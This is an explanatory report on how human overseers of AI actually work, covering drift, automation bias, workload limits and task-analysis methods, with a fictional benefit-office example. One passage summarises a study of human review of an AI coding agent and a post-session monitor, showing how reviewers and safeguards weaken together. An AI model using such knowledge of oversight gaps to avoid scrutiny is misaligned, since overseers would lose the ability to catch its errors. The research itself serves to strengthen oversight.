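# What human overseers of AI actually do: the evidence and how to gather it

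## What an oversight role says and what the overseer does

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person, the overseer, watch an AI system or check its output and step in when something is wrong. Hospitals, welfare offices, police forces, software companies and transport operators rely on it, and some laws require it, including the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk. The oversight role is the set of duties that a law, policy, job description or product instruction gives the overseer. These duties are distinct from what overseers do on an ordinary working day, which researchers investigate with methods from the study of work, such as interviews, observation and activity records.

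A statistics course at a German university shows how an overseer's work can differ from the role's description. Eight tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used for their exercises. The tutors were supposed to read anonymised chat logs, look for bad behaviour by the assistant and write feedback on at least five conversations a week. During the three-month lecture period, their feedback was used to update the assistant only once. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) explain in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that the lecturer first wanted to know how good the feedback was, and how it might change the assistant, before exposing students to the results. This precaution was sensible and broke no rule, but it meant that tutors whose job description suggested they would correct the assistant spent most of the term only commenting on it.

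### Approving and overseeing

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a working definition of human oversight produced at a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It defines oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The word "deliberate" excludes a colleague who happens to notice a mistake, because an organisation has to appoint and train overseers. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The least demanding form of effective oversight is taking over when the system fails. A harder form is catching the system's errors, and the hardest is catching them while leaving correct outputs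 alone.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two quite different jobs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate them by asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision comes out, the person is a gate, as when a payment stays frozen until somebody clicks "approve". If the decision goes ahead anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is a switch. A well-known scale of automation from 2000 treats the change from gate to switch as just one more step towards automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so doing nothing blocks it. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer goes ahead, so doing nothing allows it.

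Overseers can intervene at different times. Someone watching a live dashboard can stop a decision before it takes effect. The statistics tutors read their logs afterwards and could influence only what the assistant did later, so Faas and colleagues class their work as asynchronous. Baum and Laux also include the person who sets limits on a system in advance and revises them based on how it behaves, without watching individual decisions.

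Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone with systematic preparation who is in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce the risks. A person who routinely clicks "approve" on every case, a practice usually called rubber-stamping, is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. One person may both help run a process and oversee it, but Baum and Laux treat that as a hazard to design around, since people who run a process tend to lose critical distance from it.

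Some use the term "oversight" more broadly. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of the Dagstuhl seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, includes a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg listed approval of AI output among the human activities that can serve the aims of oversight. The broader usage is better for empirical work because organisations point to their approvers as the safeguard, and studies should find out whether those approvers exercise any judgment.

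The causal analysis also reveals a difficulty in gathering evidence. When an overseer studies an output carefully and lets it pass, the output is the same as it would have been without an overseer. Baum and Laux accept that much of good oversight consists of this kind of watching, because the overseer would have stopped a bad output. But nobody can tell from that output alone whether the overseer was attentive or absent.

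### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and derive from it four things an overseer needs: enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), the power to change it (causal power), the ability to stay attentive and follow through on a decision (self-control), and the desire to do the job properly (fitting intentions). The summary of the Dagstuhl seminar adopts the same four conditions.

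Operators can easily lose knowledge of a process without anyone noticing. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, observed that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic controller has had no time to do this, and so acts on minimal information.

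An overseer lacks power when the stop button does not work, or when the people downstream ignore the overseer's objections by default. Sterz and colleagues call these "pseudo-options". The statistics tutors were close to this position for most of the term, because the assistant carried on as before whatever they wrote.

As an example of inattention, Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person cannot help daydreaming. The job is at fault, so replacing the overseer with a more disciplined one would not help much.

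Overseers can lack the motivation to correct an AI's output without meaning any harm. Suppose the same employee has to guard an AI hiring tool against unfairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. If the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. An overseer who must file a report after every override, and who expects to have trouble justifying the override, also has a reason to let a doubtful output through.

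Sterz and colleagues argue that knowledge, power and self-control are also jointly enough for moral responsibility. An overseer who lacks any one of them is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if the job description makes the overseer accountable for it. Gaube and colleagues consider it the worst failure of oversight when an organisation gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, because this creates an illusion of control.

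Sterz and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for the four conditions. How much knowledge an overseer needs, for example, depends on the setting. Meeting all four conditions doesn't prove that an overseer catches errors in practice, so that needs separate evidence. The list is most useful as a guide to what to check, since any one of the conditions can lapse while the written role stays the same.

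### Four versions of the same job

Researchers studied the difference between a job on paper and the job in practice long before AI. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces this work to French researchers of the 1940s and 1950s who studied aptitude tests and found that the tests did not match what real jobs demanded. Two of them, the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge, published *L'analyse du travail* in 1955. In its introduction, Ombredane distinguished the requirements of a task from the way people actually meet them. Ergonomists, who study how people work and how to fit tools and tasks to them, later contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work".

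English-speaking safety researchers now mostly use a different pair of terms. *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) explains that work-as-imagined is how managers, designers or regulators suppose work happens, and work-as-done is how people carry it out. Steven Shorrock, a human factors specialist, kept both terms and added two more in a 2016 post, which Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019) quotes. Work-as-prescribed is the work as rules and procedures specify it, and work-as-disclosed is what people tell others about the work.

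In the statistics course, the prescribed work was to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. An outsider who knew only that might imagine tutors steering the assistant from week to week. Most of the evidence that Faas and colleagues analysed is work-as-disclosed, meaning what tutors said in meetings, workshops and questionnaires. Work-as-done would be what tutors did at the screen, including which conversations they opened and which they read to the end.

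*Three spaces for work-as-disclosed* (Shorrock, 2020) lists several reasons why people's accounts of work can be wrong: they may lack knowledge about the work, find technical detail hard to put into words, or fear the consequences. Overseers have particular reason to be afraid, because admitting that they approve cases without reading them means admitting that they aren't doing the job.

People's ideas of how work is done can also stay wrong for a long time. Hollnagel points out that everyone imagines their own workday each morning, but by evening they have seen how it went and adjust. People who write procedures for others, at a different time and place, get little or no such feedback. A regulator who imagines a reviewer weighing each case may never see evidence to the contrary.

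### Why a gap is not yet a fault

Hollnagel argues that a procedure can fit the work only if conditions are what its writers supposed, and they rarely are for long. He therefore rejects the assumption, roughly that of early scientific management, that every departure from the written role is a failure. *Analysis of Activities, Tasks and Work Systems* (2011), in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, gives similar reasons: environments fluctuate, random events call for responses outside the rules, and planners often schedule a task without correct knowledge of the conditions. It describes a 1972 study by Sperandio of air traffic controllers, who changed strategy in important ways as traffic grew. Sperandio interpreted the changes as attempts to simplify the work and keep the load bearable while still meeting the requirements of the task.

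Bainbridge observed that operating procedures cannot cover every possibility, so designers count on the operator to fill the gaps. She found it ironic that training teaches operators to follow instructions when they are there to think through situations the instructions don't cover.

A gap between the written role and the actual work is therefore a reason to look more closely. Hollnagel advises finding out what shapes the work and keeping its variation within acceptable limits, which is sound but leaves open where the limits lie. A rough test for an overseer is whether they would still notice when the AI is wrong. A radiologist who spends less time on plainly normal scans in order to study the hard ones departs from a uniform checking rule but may catch more errors. A radiologist who spends less time on every scan may have a similar timesheet but miss the AI's errors. The effect on other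 workers also matters. Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton (2023) note in *The importance of understanding work-as-done* that a local adaptation that keeps one worker efficient can put extra demands on people later in the process.

### How practice drifts

Adaptations also accumulate. *The archetypes of human work* (Shorrock, 2017) describes workarounds and compromises that insiders come to accept as unremarkable. Practice drifts when it moves away from the written role gradually and mostly unnoticed, and safety researchers have explained this drift in three main ways.

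Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, put forward the most general account in 1997. He pictured workers moving within a space with three edges. Past one edge, the workload is more than people will accept; past another, the organisation goes broke; past the third, accidents happen. Managers push for cheaper and faster work to avoid bankruptcy, and workers look for ways to reduce their effort. Both pressures move practice towards the edge of safe work every day, and that edge is hard to see. If a system has several layers of defence, a person who drops one check usually sees no bad result, because the other layers still work. An overseer is often one of those layers. A reviewer with a growing queue and an AI that is mostly right can read a little less of each case, save time, and see nothing go wrong.

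Scott Snook developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of an accident in April 1994 in which two American fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of an American radar aircraft assigned to control flights in the area did not intervene. Over nearly three years of operations, the units involved had each adapted the written rules to their own circumstances. The helicopters habitually used a different radio frequency from the fighters. These habits worked well enough while the units had little to do with one another. When they suddenly depended on each other, each assumed the others were still following the written rules.

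Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is about the space shuttle that broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers and managers had repeatedly found that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were damaged in ways the design did not allow for. Each time, they analysed the damage, found grounds to accept it, and then judged the next flight against what they had accepted. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. They were largely following their organisation's procedures for assessing risk and did not think they were cutting corners, so telling them to obey the rules would have changed little.

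An investigator following Rasmussen would examine the workload and cost pressure on the individual overseer. One following Snook would look between groups, for example at a software team that assumes the clinicians are checking the output and clinicians who assume the software team has tested it. One following Vaughan would read the minutes of meetings, which may record warnings and the reasons for continuing despite them.

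Snook and Vaughan both worked backwards from a disaster, which limits what their studies can show. Other units may have had the same habits for years without an accident, but such units are rarely studied. Hollnagel similarly complains that organisations feel obliged to explain how people worked when something has gone wrong, but hardly ever when it has gone right. To show drift as it happens, researchers have to go back to the same overseers repeatedly.

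### Watching a machine that is usually right

Bainbridge's paper explains why overseers might struggle even without drift. Designers who see human operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring a source where very little happens. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on such a source for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can require the operator to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is no easier, because skills fade without use and the operator needs them most when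 the system fails.

Bainbridge concluded that the person monitoring a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". The organisation installed the computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, so the overseer cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can judge only whether they look acceptable. And if human judgment was not good enough for the task, the overseer has little reason to trust their own judgment over the computer's when the two disagree.

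Experiments that preceded Bainbridge's paper support part of this. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which reuses Bainbridge's title *Ironies of Automation*, cites work by Wickens and Kessel in which operators detected system failures better when they controlled the system by hand than when they monitored automation. Strauch, a retired accident investigator, considers the ironies still unresolved. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that the human factors profession's standard remedies, including training, procedures and design, can also enlarge the problems they are supposed to solve.

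But "impossible" is too strong a word for AI oversight in general. The half-hour limit applies to watching for rare events. A caseworker who gets a new file every ten minutes has a different task, though it may be equally dull. The argument about judgment rests on the assumption that the machine is better in every respect. An overseer who knows a fact about the case that the system lacks has a reason to disagree with it, and Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators successfully spotted errors by automated systems.

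Overseers almost everywhere face automation bias, the tendency to use a system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that Sterz and colleagues quote. An overseer may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The bias is strongest with systems that work well, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when checking hardly ever finds a problem. If nothing bad happens for long enough, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

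The output can also shape the overseer's view of the case. A judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant becomes more alert to facts that support it. One remedy is to withhold the score until the judge has reached a provisional view. Withholding the output may help less in an example from Baum and Laux, where a clinician has worked with an early-warning system for years and has come to see dangerous patients as the system represents them, even when overriding it.

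Some overseers also trust a system too little, or themselves too much, and override correct outputs. An overseer's approval rate is the share of outputs they let through. A high rate is weak evidence of automation bias on its own, because a careful overseer of a very accurate system would also have one.

### Which evidence reaches which version

No single method covers all four versions of work. Thompson and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that researchers can learn what people think, remember and believe from interviews, and what they do from observation. The ILO Encyclopaedia favours evidence that arises unprompted during the work, because people who describe their work later may misremember it and tend to tidy up their reasons. Even with close observation, researchers must infer what the overseer is thinking. The table applies these points to the main kinds of evidence about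 overseers. Its second row includes cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what a person must notice, know and decide to do a task well. A planted error is a known mistake that a tester puts into the overseer's work.

| Kind of evidence | Version of work it reaches | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laws, policies, job descriptions | Prescribed, with hints of what the writers imagined | Silent on practice |
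| Cognitive task analysis | Disclosed; also done, if the analyst watches the work | Thinking remains an inference |
| Interviews | Disclosed | Memory, tidied-up reasons, fear of consequences |
| Observation | Done, while the observer is present | People may work differently when someone is watching |
| Records of approvals, overrides and review times | Traces of work-as-done | No view of attention or reasons |
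| Studies over months | Change in work-as-disclosed or work-as-done, depending on the method | Slow, and often small |
| Tests with planted errors | Done, for the kinds of error in the test | Real errors may look different |
| Investigations after harm | Prescribed and disclosed, plus whatever traces of work-as-done survive | Hindsight, and only cases that went wrong |

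## Cognitive task analysis of an overseer's job

A policy that requires an officer to "review each decision" leaves out how long a review takes, which records the officer has to open and what the officer must know to spot a mistake. Cognitive task analysis is a way to learn these things from people who do the work well. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the term to the late 1970s, when machines were taking over repetitive physical work. The older kind of task analysis recorded visible actions, so it missed most of the thinking people still had to do.

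A fictional benefit office, with invented figures, illustrates the methods. An AI system drafts decisions on claims for housing support, and an officer must review every draft before the decision goes out. Each officer receives 120 drafts in a six-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each.

### One incident, told four times

The critical decision method is an interview about a single real event. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a manual for US defence research programmes, describes four passes through the event, which together take 90 minutes to two hours or more. On the first pass, the interviewer helps the expert choose an incident, usually a difficult and unusual one in which the expert made the key decisions, and the expert recounts it briefly from start to finish. On the second, the interviewer and expert build a timeline and mark each point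 where the expert acted or the expert's understanding changed. On the third, the interviewer asks what the expert noticed at each point on the timeline, where the information came from and what the expert was trying to achieve. On the last, the interviewer asks how things might have gone if the facts had been different.

An officer in the benefit office might recall a draft that refused support to a fruit picker because her income was too high. The officer disagreed and changed the decision. The timeline shows that the officer noticed that all the payslips were from June to August, opened the tax record, found no winter income and telephoned the claimant. The interviewer asks why the payslips looked odd, and the officer explains that local farms hire only for the summer, which the draft did not mention. The interviewer then asks what would have happened if the draft had come up at the end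 of the day with 30 others waiting, and the officer admits that they would probably have signed it.

The analyst now has a timeline and, for each decision, a list of the cues and knowledge behind it. According to Militello, questions about an event they lived through help experts describe skills that they otherwise find hard to put into words. The method has a gap when used to study oversight, because officers can recount only the errors they noticed or later heard about. A bad draft that they signed without questioning it looks to them like any other draft, so an analyst who wants such cases has to find them elsewhere, for instance among successful appeals.

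### Three shorter interviews

Most of an overseer's day is routine, and people remember little of it. *Designing for implementation* describes how researchers studying screening for intimate partner violence in hospital trauma care in Alberta used the critical decision method for unusual cases and applied cognitive task analysis for ordinary ones. Applied cognitive task analysis consists of three interviews, which an analyst can also use separately. Militello led the two-and-a-half-year project that produced it for the US Navy, which wanted a method that its course designers and instructors could use without a long apprenticeship.

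The first interview produces a task diagram. The expert divides the job into three to six steps and says which take hard thinking, such as judging or solving problems. Dominguez and colleagues allow 30 to 60 minutes for this, while Militello puts it at 20 minutes or less. The benefit officers might name five steps: read the application, check income and household, check the rule, compare the draft's reasons with its result, and sign or return the draft. They might call the second and third steps hard.

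In the second interview, the knowledge audit, the analyst asks for examples of things that experts can do and beginners cannot. The prompts cover skills such as noticing patterns, seeing that something expected has not happened, and knowing when the standard procedure won't work. For each example, the analyst records why it is hard for novices and which cues the expert uses. An audit takes one to two hours, and Dominguez and colleagues recommend at least three or four experts. One of their optional prompts suits overseers well. The analyst notes that novices usually believe their equipment, then asks the expert when experience kept them from being misled by it. A benefit officer might answer that the drafts treat a missing payslip as a month without pay.

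In the simulation interview, every expert works through the same scenario, on paper or in a simulator, and lists its main events and decisions. For each one, the analyst then asks what is going on, what the expert would do, which cues matter, what else could explain the situation and what mistakes a beginner would make. This takes another one to two hours. All the officers see the same file, so if three open the tax record and a fourth does not, the analyst can attribute the difference to the officers.

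Militello tested whether beginners could use the three interviews. After a six-hour workshop, graduate students new to the methods interviewed firefighters (12 students) or naval electronic warfare technicians (11 students). Cognitive psychologists and experts in the two jobs rated the results, and the students had mostly collected accurate, relevant information about how the experts think. This is good news for an organisation that cannot afford a specialist. But the ratings covered only what the students had found, so the students could have missed a great deal and still scored well.

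Based on the interview times in the toolkit, all three interviews plus one critical decision interview would take four to seven hours per officer, or 16 to 28 hours for four officers, not including analysis. A larger study needs much more time and more people. For surgical procedures, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* suggests three to six months and typically more than 15 experts.

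### Thinking aloud

In all of these interviews, people explain their work before or after doing it, whereas in a think-aloud session they talk while they work. *Aggregating Patient Safety and Status Information in the Electronic Health Record* describes a typical protocol. Clinicians receive information about two patients, open a prototype of a decision tool, and use it as they normally would, saying what they are doing and thinking without being interrupted.

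The analyst then has to make sense of hours of transcript. *Clinical decision support system for child and adolescent mental health services* describes doing this in three stages. The researchers first split the transcripts into short segments and picked out the things that clinicians mentioned, such as a patient or an assessment. Then they worked out how the clinicians related these things to one another. Finally, they identified the steps of reasoning and sorted them into categories. The result is a map of how a person got from the information on the screen to a decision.

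*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) shows why the screen is worth recording too. The researchers watched clinicians reason through patient cases with AI displays, noted which pieces of AI information each one saw, and described the AI's role wherever it clearly influenced their thinking. In one case they found a link between seeing diuretics mentioned on the display and deciding to give them, although the clinicians gave differing accounts of how the AI had affected them. Across all four patient cases, clinicians took up plans that the display mentioned, especially those it recommended. Any one of these clinicians might have chosen the drug anyway, but an analyst who had only asked them about the AI's influence would have formed a different view of it.

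In the benefit office, the analyst could give officers real drafts and have them think aloud while software records which documents they open. An officer may say "income looks fine" after reading only the income figure in the draft.

### How one activity disturbs another

These methods examine one person's work at a time. An officer's work also depends on the people who collect the payslips, those who set the daily target and those who update the AI. Hollnagel devised the functional resonance analysis method to study these connections.

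*Coming to Grips*, a study of nurses on a neurological ward, explains how to build a model from field notes. The researcher marks the actions and events in the notes, groups the related ones, and turns them into activities with verbs for names, such as "review the draft". Each activity, or "function", can have up to six aspects:

- input, which starts the activity or which the activity transforms
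- output, the result
- preconditions, which must hold before it starts
- resources, which it uses up
- controls, such as rules and guidance
- time limits

The researcher draws a line between two functions wherever the output of one supplies an aspect of the other, and then asks how ordinary variation in one function would affect the rest.

Suppose an update to the benefit office's AI makes the drafts longer and better written, so each takes a minute more to read. The officers still have three minutes for each one, so they open the tax record less often. More wrong refusals go out and more claimants appeal. The appeals team asks the officers to explain their old decisions, which leaves less time for new drafts. An analyst looking for a faulty component or a careless officer would find neither, because nothing has broken down and everyone has followed the rules.

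Medication double-checks in hospitals, in which a second person confirms the drug and the dose, are a close parallel to AI oversight. According to *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, Schutijser and colleagues used the method to study these checks and found that time pressure, interruptions and a mismatch of resources led staff to do them superficially or skip them.

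The time the method takes depends on how much work somebody has to watch. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, for example, models 28 observations of wound care. The diagrams can also become too complicated to use, and *Using FRAM visualisations in quality improvement projects* warns that health professionals without experience of the method may find them hard to understand.

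*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies functional resonance analysis to human review of an AI coding agent, a system that writes and runs software. It models a generic AI company that uses such an agent on its own code. A human reviewer helps decide whether to accept each change, using the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and a risk score from a monitoring system. However, the monitor examines the agent's work only after a session ends, so the score may arrive after the change has been added to the code.

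Two of the four patterns that Carlucci and colleagues identified directly affect the reviewer. In the first, the agent's explanation comes with its code, so the reviewer reads what the code is meant to do before or while judging what it does. The reviewer then tends to confirm the agent's intention instead of examining the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a careful reviewer with plenty of time would have the same problem. The second pattern is drift of the kind Rasmussen described, but it affects several safeguards at once. Exceptions to the rules pile up, staff remove alarms that have never caught anything, and the volume of code grows while the reviewers' capacity does not. These changes respond to the same pressures, so the safeguards weaken together, and one may no longer catch what another misses.

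Both patterns are plausible but remain hypotheses. Carlucci and colleagues built their model from public documents and acknowledge that it represents work-as-imagined, although the method is meant to model work-as-done. They also had to drop the method's usual assumption that technology varies little, because AI agents vary a lot.

### The nine-minute check

In the benefit office, the analyst combines the interview and think-aloud results into a list of what a real check needs. The times come from officers who checked files without thinking aloud, since talking can slow people down.

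| Step | Cue that something may be wrong | Knowledge | Records | Judgment | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the application | A fact that the draft leaves out, such as a new baby | Which facts change a claim | Application form, letters | Is anything important missing? | 2 |
| Check income and household | Payslips from one season only, or a missing month | Local work patterns, how the AI treats gaps | Payslips, tax record, address register | Do the figures describe a normal year? | 3 |
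| Check the rule | A rule that officers rarely use | Exceptions and recent changes | Regulations, office guidance | Does the rule fit these facts? | 2 |
| Compare reasons with result | Reasons that would suit any claimant | What an appeal panel expects | Draft letter, earlier decisions | Do the reasons support the result? | 1 |
| Sign, change or return | A doubt that the file cannot settle | Limits of the officer's authority | Case notes | Is the officer sure enough to sign? | 1 |

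A full check takes nine minutes, so fully checking all 120 drafts would take 18 hours. The officer has six hours a day, which is enough for at most 40 full checks.

An officer can fully check 40 drafts only by spending no time on the other 80. If the officer fully checks *k* drafts and spends *s* minutes on each of the rest, then 9*k* + *s*(120 − *k*) = 360. The officer can fully check 35 drafts when spending half a minute on each of the rest, 30 when spending one minute, and 17 when spending two. Looking at every draft therefore leaves less time for the checks that would find the difficult errors.

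An error in the analyst's nine-minute estimate would have little effect on the main conclusion. If a full check took six minutes, an officer could complete 60. The office's claim that every draft gets a full review is false if a check takes more than three minutes on average.

Reviewers of AI-drafted medical notes have a similar problem. *For the record*, a review of research on software that listens to consultations and writes them up, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't on the page. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* quotes an online discussion in which a clinician described receiving a well-written AI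 discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the patient's medicines but left out the reasons for an unusual combination of painkillers. To repair such a summary, a reviewer has to spot the gap and then recover the reasoning from the source records, just as a reviewer in the benefit office would have to read the file as well as the draft.

### Which 40?

Given the time budget, officers must be choosing which drafts to check fully, whether or not anyone has told them to. How they choose matters as much as how well they check. Suppose six of the 120 drafts are wrong and a full check always finds the error. An officer who picks 40 drafts at random will catch two of the six on average. One who knows where the AI goes wrong might catch all six, while one who picks the shortest files might catch none. Picking short files is tempting because an officer could check more than 40 of them in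 the same time.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what people do when they check an AI system's grading. The researchers held workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology who all had experience of grading in their subject. Each participant received two exercises with 41 student answers each, already graded by an AI system, and had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. The researchers told them that university rules required a human overseer, and asked them to think about how they would approach the task if they did it again. Some of these researchers later followed the statistics tutors.

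Most participants started by grading every answer themselves and comparing their points with the AI's. In all four groups, people concluded that this was inefficient and that they could not finish. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the AI but, "because of the formatting of the answers", went back to grading as before.

Participants then selected answers to check, for different reasons. Some wanted to find points that the AI had awarded wrongly, so they looked at answers with zero or full marks or with unusual content, where they expected the AI to do worse. Others looked for students the AI had failed by marking too strictly. In every group, people also discussed getting through the task quickly and having fun, for example by checking the answers that were easiest to grade.

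Each of these choices would let different errors through. In the benefit office, an officer who concentrates on refusals protects claimants from wrongly losing support but misses overpayments, and one who concentrates on approvals does the reverse. One participant in the workshops suggested starting with the answers where the AI was least confident. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its mistakes, but the overseer would pay less attention to errors the AI makes with confidence.

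The workshops show how people approach an unfamiliar oversight task in its first 20 minutes. The participants had never used AI for grading, and no student's mark depended on what they did. Faas and colleagues wanted ideas for a better interface, so the study is weak evidence of how many errors each approach would catch. But the participants' first reaction was to redo the AI's work in full, which suggests it is risky to set an overseer's workload by assuming that people will skim sensibly from the start.

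Working clinicians also check selectively. In a survey reported in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians who used AI to draft documents verified 70% of the content on average. They may have concentrated on the passages most likely to be wrong, or they may have grown complacent, but the survey could not show which. Clinicians checked more if they trusted the AI less or had encountered errors before.

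A task analyst can learn more about how overseers choose what to check than a survey would show. In the benefit office, the analyst could give each officer the same 20 drafts and one hour, which keeps the real pace of three minutes per draft, and ask the officer to think aloud about which files to open. In the knowledge audit, the analyst can also ask what kinds of draft the officer signs after reading only the summary. Officers may be reluctant to answer, which is also a problem in interviews with working overseers.

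### Mostly studies of tools under design

Researchers have mostly used these methods to decide what an AI system should do. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) describes cognitive task analysis as typically used to inform system design. Even the version of the knowledge audit that Dominguez and colleagues recommend for AI is for system designers.

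Hepenstal, Zhang and colleagues, in *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis*, used the critical decision method with defence intelligence analysts. They interviewed seven but left out one whose role was very different. The other six each described a memorable piece of analysis from beginning to end. One researcher coded the transcripts and drew a diagram of each analyst's reasoning, which the analyst then checked. The six worked on subjects as different as cyber threats and shipping, but they described similar stages. They recognised what a customer needed, used intuition and followed lines of inquiry, and reached a claim they could defend.

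The most important finding for oversight is that analysts learn what is normal through the dull work of regularly reading incoming reports, and later rely on that knowledge to notice what is unusual. Hepenstal and colleagues warn that a system that automatically extracted names and facts from the reports would save time but could deprive analysts of this background. Bainbridge made a similar point about control-room operators, whose skills fade without use. The study is small and relies on analysts' accounts of how they learn. It did not observe what happened to analysts after a machine took over the reading. Anyone planning to turn analysts into overseers should still take the warning seriously, because overseers would need the knowledge that the new system could keep them from acquiring.

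Other researchers have studied how to divide work between people and AI. In *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024) used task analyses of three scientific jobs (annotating genomes, curating biological collections and growing protein crystals) to recommend whether AI should do the task alone, support a person's decision or work with the person in a longer exchange. They point out that a detailed analysis can take more time and expertise than a small project has.

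Intensive care has received particular attention. *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* identified six core tasks from observations of 30 morning shifts, each eight and a half hours long. The researchers then surveyed 19 data scientists and interviewed 61 clinicians about how far AI should support or take over such work. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) relies on much less evidence, from interviews of about 35 minutes with seven clinicians, none of them consultants. The diuretics study and the wound-care observations were also used to help design new systems.

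Such work can still help an overseer. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of 21 qualitative studies, found that clinicians often questioned an AI's assessment of an individual patient because the system lacked context that they had. Listing the information that people have and the system lacks is a good start on deciding what an overseer should check. But designers do this work to decide what a tool should offer, so someone studying oversight still has to find out what people do once the tool is running, the queue is long and the AI is usually right.

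Few studies come close to that second question. The grading workshops simulated an oversight task, and Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed one from documents. The statistics tutors oversaw a deployed system, but the researchers did no formal task analysis. Such an analysis might have helped. Faas and colleagues report that tutors were unsure exactly how the assistant should behave, and one tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but taken the opposite view in another. A simulation interview in which all eight tutors read the same chat could have exposed the disagreement before the term began.

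### How far to trust the result

Experts cannot report everything they do. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and offer plausible explanations instead. A benefit officer may sincerely say that the payslips made them look more closely at a case, when the real reason was an unusual surname or a badly written letter.

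Militello cites evidence for these methods. In one early study, people described the same incidents in the same way three and five months after a first interview. In other work, independent nurses judged the findings of critical decision interviews accurate and useful, and the interviews revealed skills missing from existing training materials. Training based on such interviews has since improved recognition of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at a children's hospital. So experts' accounts contain usable knowledge, but a consistent account can still be wrong, and a cue that helps train a beginner may not be the one the expert actually used. Screen recordings and timings help because they do not depend on the expert's memory.

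The result also depends on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly produce a different model and different hazards. They used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, which may have affected what they considered. Hepenstal and colleagues had one person code everything for consistency, so we don't know what a second coder would have seen. In the benefit office, one analyst might count a telephone call to the claimant as part of a full check and another might not. If the first estimated 12 minutes per check and the second six, an officer could fully check 30 drafts by the first estimate and 60 by the second. The office should have two analysts work separately and publish what each of them counted as a check.

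A less obvious bias is that the methods direct the analyst to the hardest decisions, because they were built to capture skill under pressure. Much of an overseer's difficulty is in staying attentive through easy drafts, such as the 90th of the day. An officer may know how to spot seasonal payslips and still fail to do so after five hours of drafts that were fine. The fourth pass of the critical decision method can ask about fatigue and queues, but the answers are still guesses about how the officer would behave.

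A task analysis establishes what oversight requires, so it is better for disproving a claim that oversight took place than for confirming one. If an officer signed 120 drafts in six hours and a full check takes nine minutes, the officer did not fully check them all. If the office cut the load to 30 drafts, full checks would take four and a half hours, and the officer would have time to do them. But the officer might instead sign the drafts by mid-morning and spend the rest of the day on something else, and the table of cues and records would look the same whether or not the officer did the checks.

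## Interviews with people who oversee AI

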